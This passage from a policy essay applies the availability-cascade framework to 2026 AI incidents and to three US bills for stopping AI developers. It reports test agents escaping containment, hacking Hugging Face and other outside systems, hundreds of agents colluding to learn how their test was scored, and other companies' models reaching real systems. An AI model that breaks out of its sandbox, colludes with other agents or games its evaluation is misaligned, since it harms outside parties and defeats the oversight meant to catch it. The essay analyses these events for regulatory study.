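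*Slaughter* concerns the president's power, so it does not prevent states from protecting their own regulators. California's utilities commissioners, for example, serve six-year terms, and only the legislature can remove them. But Congress could override state AI laws, and a state would struggle to match the federal government's access to secret intelligence.

Congress could also put AI testers in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. The president cannot dismiss that office's head, who serves a 15-year term. A similar AI body could keep its experts when the president changes and publish their findings. But it could not license models or fine developers. If it reported that a model was too dangerous to release, only officials whom the president can dismiss could stop the release.

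## How each approach would have handled the AI incidents of 2026

Kuran and Sunstein ended their article by revisiting their case studies and imagining that their reforms had already been in place. The same exercise for the AI incidents of 2026 relies on reasoning and cannot prove what would have happened, because nobody can observe how the year would have gone under a different regulator. Hindsight also makes good advice look easier to give than it was.

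### From the July attack to the November elections

From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's technical report says the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. That week, Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reported that the agents had been trying to get the test's answer sheets. OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents had also accessed four other public services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

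Other companies reported similar failures. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet from environments run by external testers and entered the real systems of three organisations. Meta admitted that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in the test setup gave the model internet access.

On 26 August METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an independent investigation of the July attack. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

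In September the debate shifted from test security to human survival. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade". On 12 September Dario Amodei published his essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him the same day. Two days later Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company, but the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and no court can enforce it.

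Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress had by then introduced several AI bills. Three of them would let the government stop a developer:

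| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Computing worth more than $100 million | Trained with at least 10^25 operations |
| Main duty | Publish a safety plan and accept outside checks | Keep the ability to shut a system down | Pause development, and never build superintelligence |
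| Who can stop a system | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | A new Department of AI |
| What justifies stopping it | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened | Nothing further, because the pause comes first |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license independent organisations to assess the largest developers. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An assessor who found such a risk imminent would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary could then suspend a model's development, internal use or release.

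Developers would hire their own assessors, an arrangement that encouraged pollution auditors in Gujarat to file false reports. The bill partly offsets this by taking away an assessor's licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. A critical post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, lists the under secretary's many duties, from licensing assessors to reviewing every incident report. The under secretary would need to be given staff to carry them out.

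Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after deciding that a serious incident had occurred. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. Ignoring an order could cost it $20 million a day.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would halt advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department was fully staffed and had written safety rules (The Standard, 2026). It would permanently ban systems that surpass people across most fields or could disempower humanity. It would also ban "AI building AI" and require developers to have a federal charter, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

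None of the three had become law by early December. Keith (2026) wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would not override stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

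### A cascade or a response to evidence

Checking what each new statement adds helps distinguish a cascade from a justified alarm. In a cascade, people mostly repeat a claim, which may grow even though the known facts stay the same. When people are responding to evidence, separate sources find the same fault, and investigators with access to the records confirm or correct the first account.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much it matters whether reports are independent. Suppose a report of an escape is three times as likely when companies generally contain their test models badly as when they contain them well. An official who starts with even odds that containment is generally bad should move to 3 to 1 after one report. Five independent reports would raise the odds to 243 to 1, but five retellings of the same report would leave them at 3 to 1.

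The alarm of July and August looks mostly like a response to evidence. Three companies had admitted to five incidents, even though doing so was embarrassing, and METR corrected the early account of the agents' goals. The disclosures were not fully independent, because OpenAI's admission may have led other companies to search their own records and made it less damaging for them to admit incidents. But the incidents themselves were separate. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's occurred in tests going back to April, before the attack on Hugging Face.

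This evidence supports the claim that developers could not reliably contain models under test. Some of the escapes resulted partly from badly configured tests, so they reflect carelessness as well as the models' behavior. The escapes are much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone within a decade. In the July attack, hundreds of agents cooperated without permission, which is one step in some accounts of how people could lose control, but the attack doesn't show how likely the remaining steps are.

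The events of September look more like a cascade. Three rival executives endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, which left little time to check its argument. They may have reached the same view earlier from their own companies' tests, or each may have thought that disagreeing would look reckless. The anonymous surveys that Kuran and Sunstein proposed could help distinguish between these explanations, at least among the companies' staff.

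Sanders said that "nearly every day, there is a frightening new story" about companies losing control of AI. The number of stories is a poor measure, since one incident can produce hundreds. On 6 August, Representative Ted Lieu cited ongoing hacks as a reason to pass his Kill Switch Act that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Anthropic's disclosures had just given him new evidence, but some of the hacks were months old.

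The dates of the bills suggest that panic did not produce them all. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), dated 2 June, already provided for licensed assessors and had a similar definition of catastrophic risk. The draft of the Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI identified its agents. The attack may still have helped the sponsors win support, and availability entrepreneurs often have a proposal ready when an accident happens. Sanders and Casar announced their ban in September, when alarm was much higher.

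The same signs apply to reassurance. Trump questioned the motives of those giving the warnings, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever requested rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Executives who ask for costly rules may be sincere, or they may expect the rules to hurt competitors more. Neither possibility is evidence about the danger. If his supporters repeat "hoax" until worried Republicans stop speaking up, that will be an unavailability cascade.

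The elections are no evidence about the danger either, since voters were choosing candidates.

### Cost-benefit review and a ranking body

Before July, OIRA had no federal rule to review on the containment of test models, so ordinary cost-benefit review would have produced no recommendations. The larger OIRA that Kuran and Sunstein wanted could have sent engineers to inspect test environments, and they might have found that better isolation was cheap.

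By August, analysts could have used the incidents as accident records. Suppose an isolation rule costs $100 million a year and prevents four out of five break-ins a year, each of which would do $50 million of damage on average. The rule prevents $200 million of damage a year, twice its cost, so it passes a cost-benefit test without any estimate of the risk of extinction. The $1 trillion pause would still pass only if the yearly chance of a catastrophe that killed 10 million people were at least 1 in 71, and analysts can't tell from five break-ins during tests whether the chance is that high. The advice would have been the same in November, because an election doesn't change any of these numbers.

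This approach would have undervalued the July attack as a warning because it counts damage, and breaking into a few companies does little damage compared with what the same agents might do elsewhere. Analysts would need to add the value of what the attack revealed about future risks, which they have no standard way to calculate.

Congress could also write the cost-benefit test badly. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $500 billion and an expected loss of $400 billion, equivalent to about 28,000 deaths at the official value of a life. Its safeguards would pass even if spending another $1 billion on them would halve that loss. A proper analysis would compare the cost of each extra safeguard with the harm it prevents.

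A risk-ranking body might have done better before July because it could have demanded unpublished incident reports. If Anthropic had already noticed its earliest escape, the body could have warned other developers before the attack on Hugging Face. Without those reports, the body would probably have put loss of control in a broad tier with a very wide range and recommended more research.

After METR's investigation, the ranking body could have moved escapes during testing up its list and sent the Commerce Department a public letter. If it had sent the letter on 26 August, the department would have had 90 days to answer, until 24 November, three weeks after the elections. The department might have replied that it had no power over private tests, but the new Congress would then at least have known which power was missing.

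The House caucus plans a rapid-response group that would assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress. Its speed would help in an emergency, but the group will naturally concentrate on whatever has just happened. A ranking body would also have to compare the July attack with dangers that made no news that summer, though it could still miss a danger that nobody had reported to it.

### Maximin and a citizens' panel

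Under maximin, the best policy would have been the same before July, in August and in November, because the worst outcome never changed. Officials who already considered extinction from AI a credible threat would have wanted a pause all along. The July attack matters only for those who had doubted the threat, because testers had seen agents leave confinement and work together against outsiders. Those observations are a better reason to call the threat credible than the number of executives who endorsed an essay.

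A regulator using maximin would have missed most of the practical problems with a pause. The Standard reports that under the Sanders and Casar bill, nobody could modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause. Unless the bill makes an exception for repairs, a developer could not retrain a released model to remove a dangerous fault. The pause would also last until the department was fully staffed, so a dispute over appointments could prolong it while patients waited for new treatments.

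The pause would not bind foreign developers either. Sanders accepts that avoiding the most dangerous forms of AI requires an agreement with China, and he compares such an agreement to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Officials who preferred a margin of safety to maximin could have taken a smaller step in August, such as stopping hacking tests until outside engineers had checked the tests' isolation.

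A citizens' panel that met in the spring would have had little reason to discuss test environments, but it could have agreed that a company should not expose people to danger without their consent. That principle turned out to matter because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test and had nothing to gain from it.

In August the panel should have waited for the investigators, which would have left it with no advice for legislators who wanted to act at once. By November its members could have questioned METR and OpenAI, then answered questions missing from the exit polls, such as how long they would accept a delay in new products in return for safer testing. They would still have needed engineers to tell them which safeguards worked, and no panel can meet quickly enough to deal with an attack in progress.

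### Learning from use and an adaptive rule

Supporters of learning from use would have let the tests continue before July and asked for prompt reports of anything that went wrong. The clearest thing this approach would have missed is the attack on Hugging Face, an outside company. The agents attacked it during a closed test, seemingly the ideal small trial, so gradual adoption gave the company no protection.

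In August, this approach would have rightly called for finding the cause, publishing it and helping other developers avoid the same mistake. The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act fits this approach, since it would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for tracking and monitoring AI agents. The Kill Switch Act fits it less well. It would require companies to report an incident to the government within 15 days, but it would exempt the non-public information they submit from disclosure laws, so other developers might learn nothing from the incident.

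By November, supporters should have asked whether escapes were becoming rarer. To find out, the government would have needed reports of every escape, including minor ones during tests, not just those that companies chose to announce. If escapes continued at the same rate after everyone knew about the fault, the case for stricter duties would be much stronger.

An adaptive rule would have had to exist before July to be of much use. If a model under test entered an outside system without permission, the rule might have required the developer to stop similar tests until an independent engineer confirmed that the fault was gone. That duty would have started automatically in July, without Congress first having to agree on the chance of extinction.

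Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional emergency order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary can renew a final order only with a new finding. Suppose the secretary had decided on 21 July that the agents posed an imminent catastrophic risk and suspended them. The provisional order would have expired on 4 September, nine days after METR's report. A final order issued that day would have lasted until 3 December, a month after the elections. Officials would have had to reconsider the suspension once with much better evidence and again after the campaign was over.

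But the July attack might not have met the bill's conditions. It was probably reportable as a loss of control, yet nothing known about it suggests it caused 50 casualties or $1 billion of property damage. The secretary could have suspended the agents only after finding that the agents might soon do something much worse.

The Kill Switch Act has a larger gap. Although it was written with runaway AI in mind, it may not cover the year's best-known case. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left it, since the bill says red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment. The company could reply that "other structured testing" has no such limit. The sponsors probably included the exclusion to avoid punishing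 developers for discovering bad behaviour in a laboratory, which is a sensible aim.

Scheduled revision could correct such a mistake if officials are allowed to revise in the right direction. The FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to review its computing threshold at least every two years but allows only increases. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.
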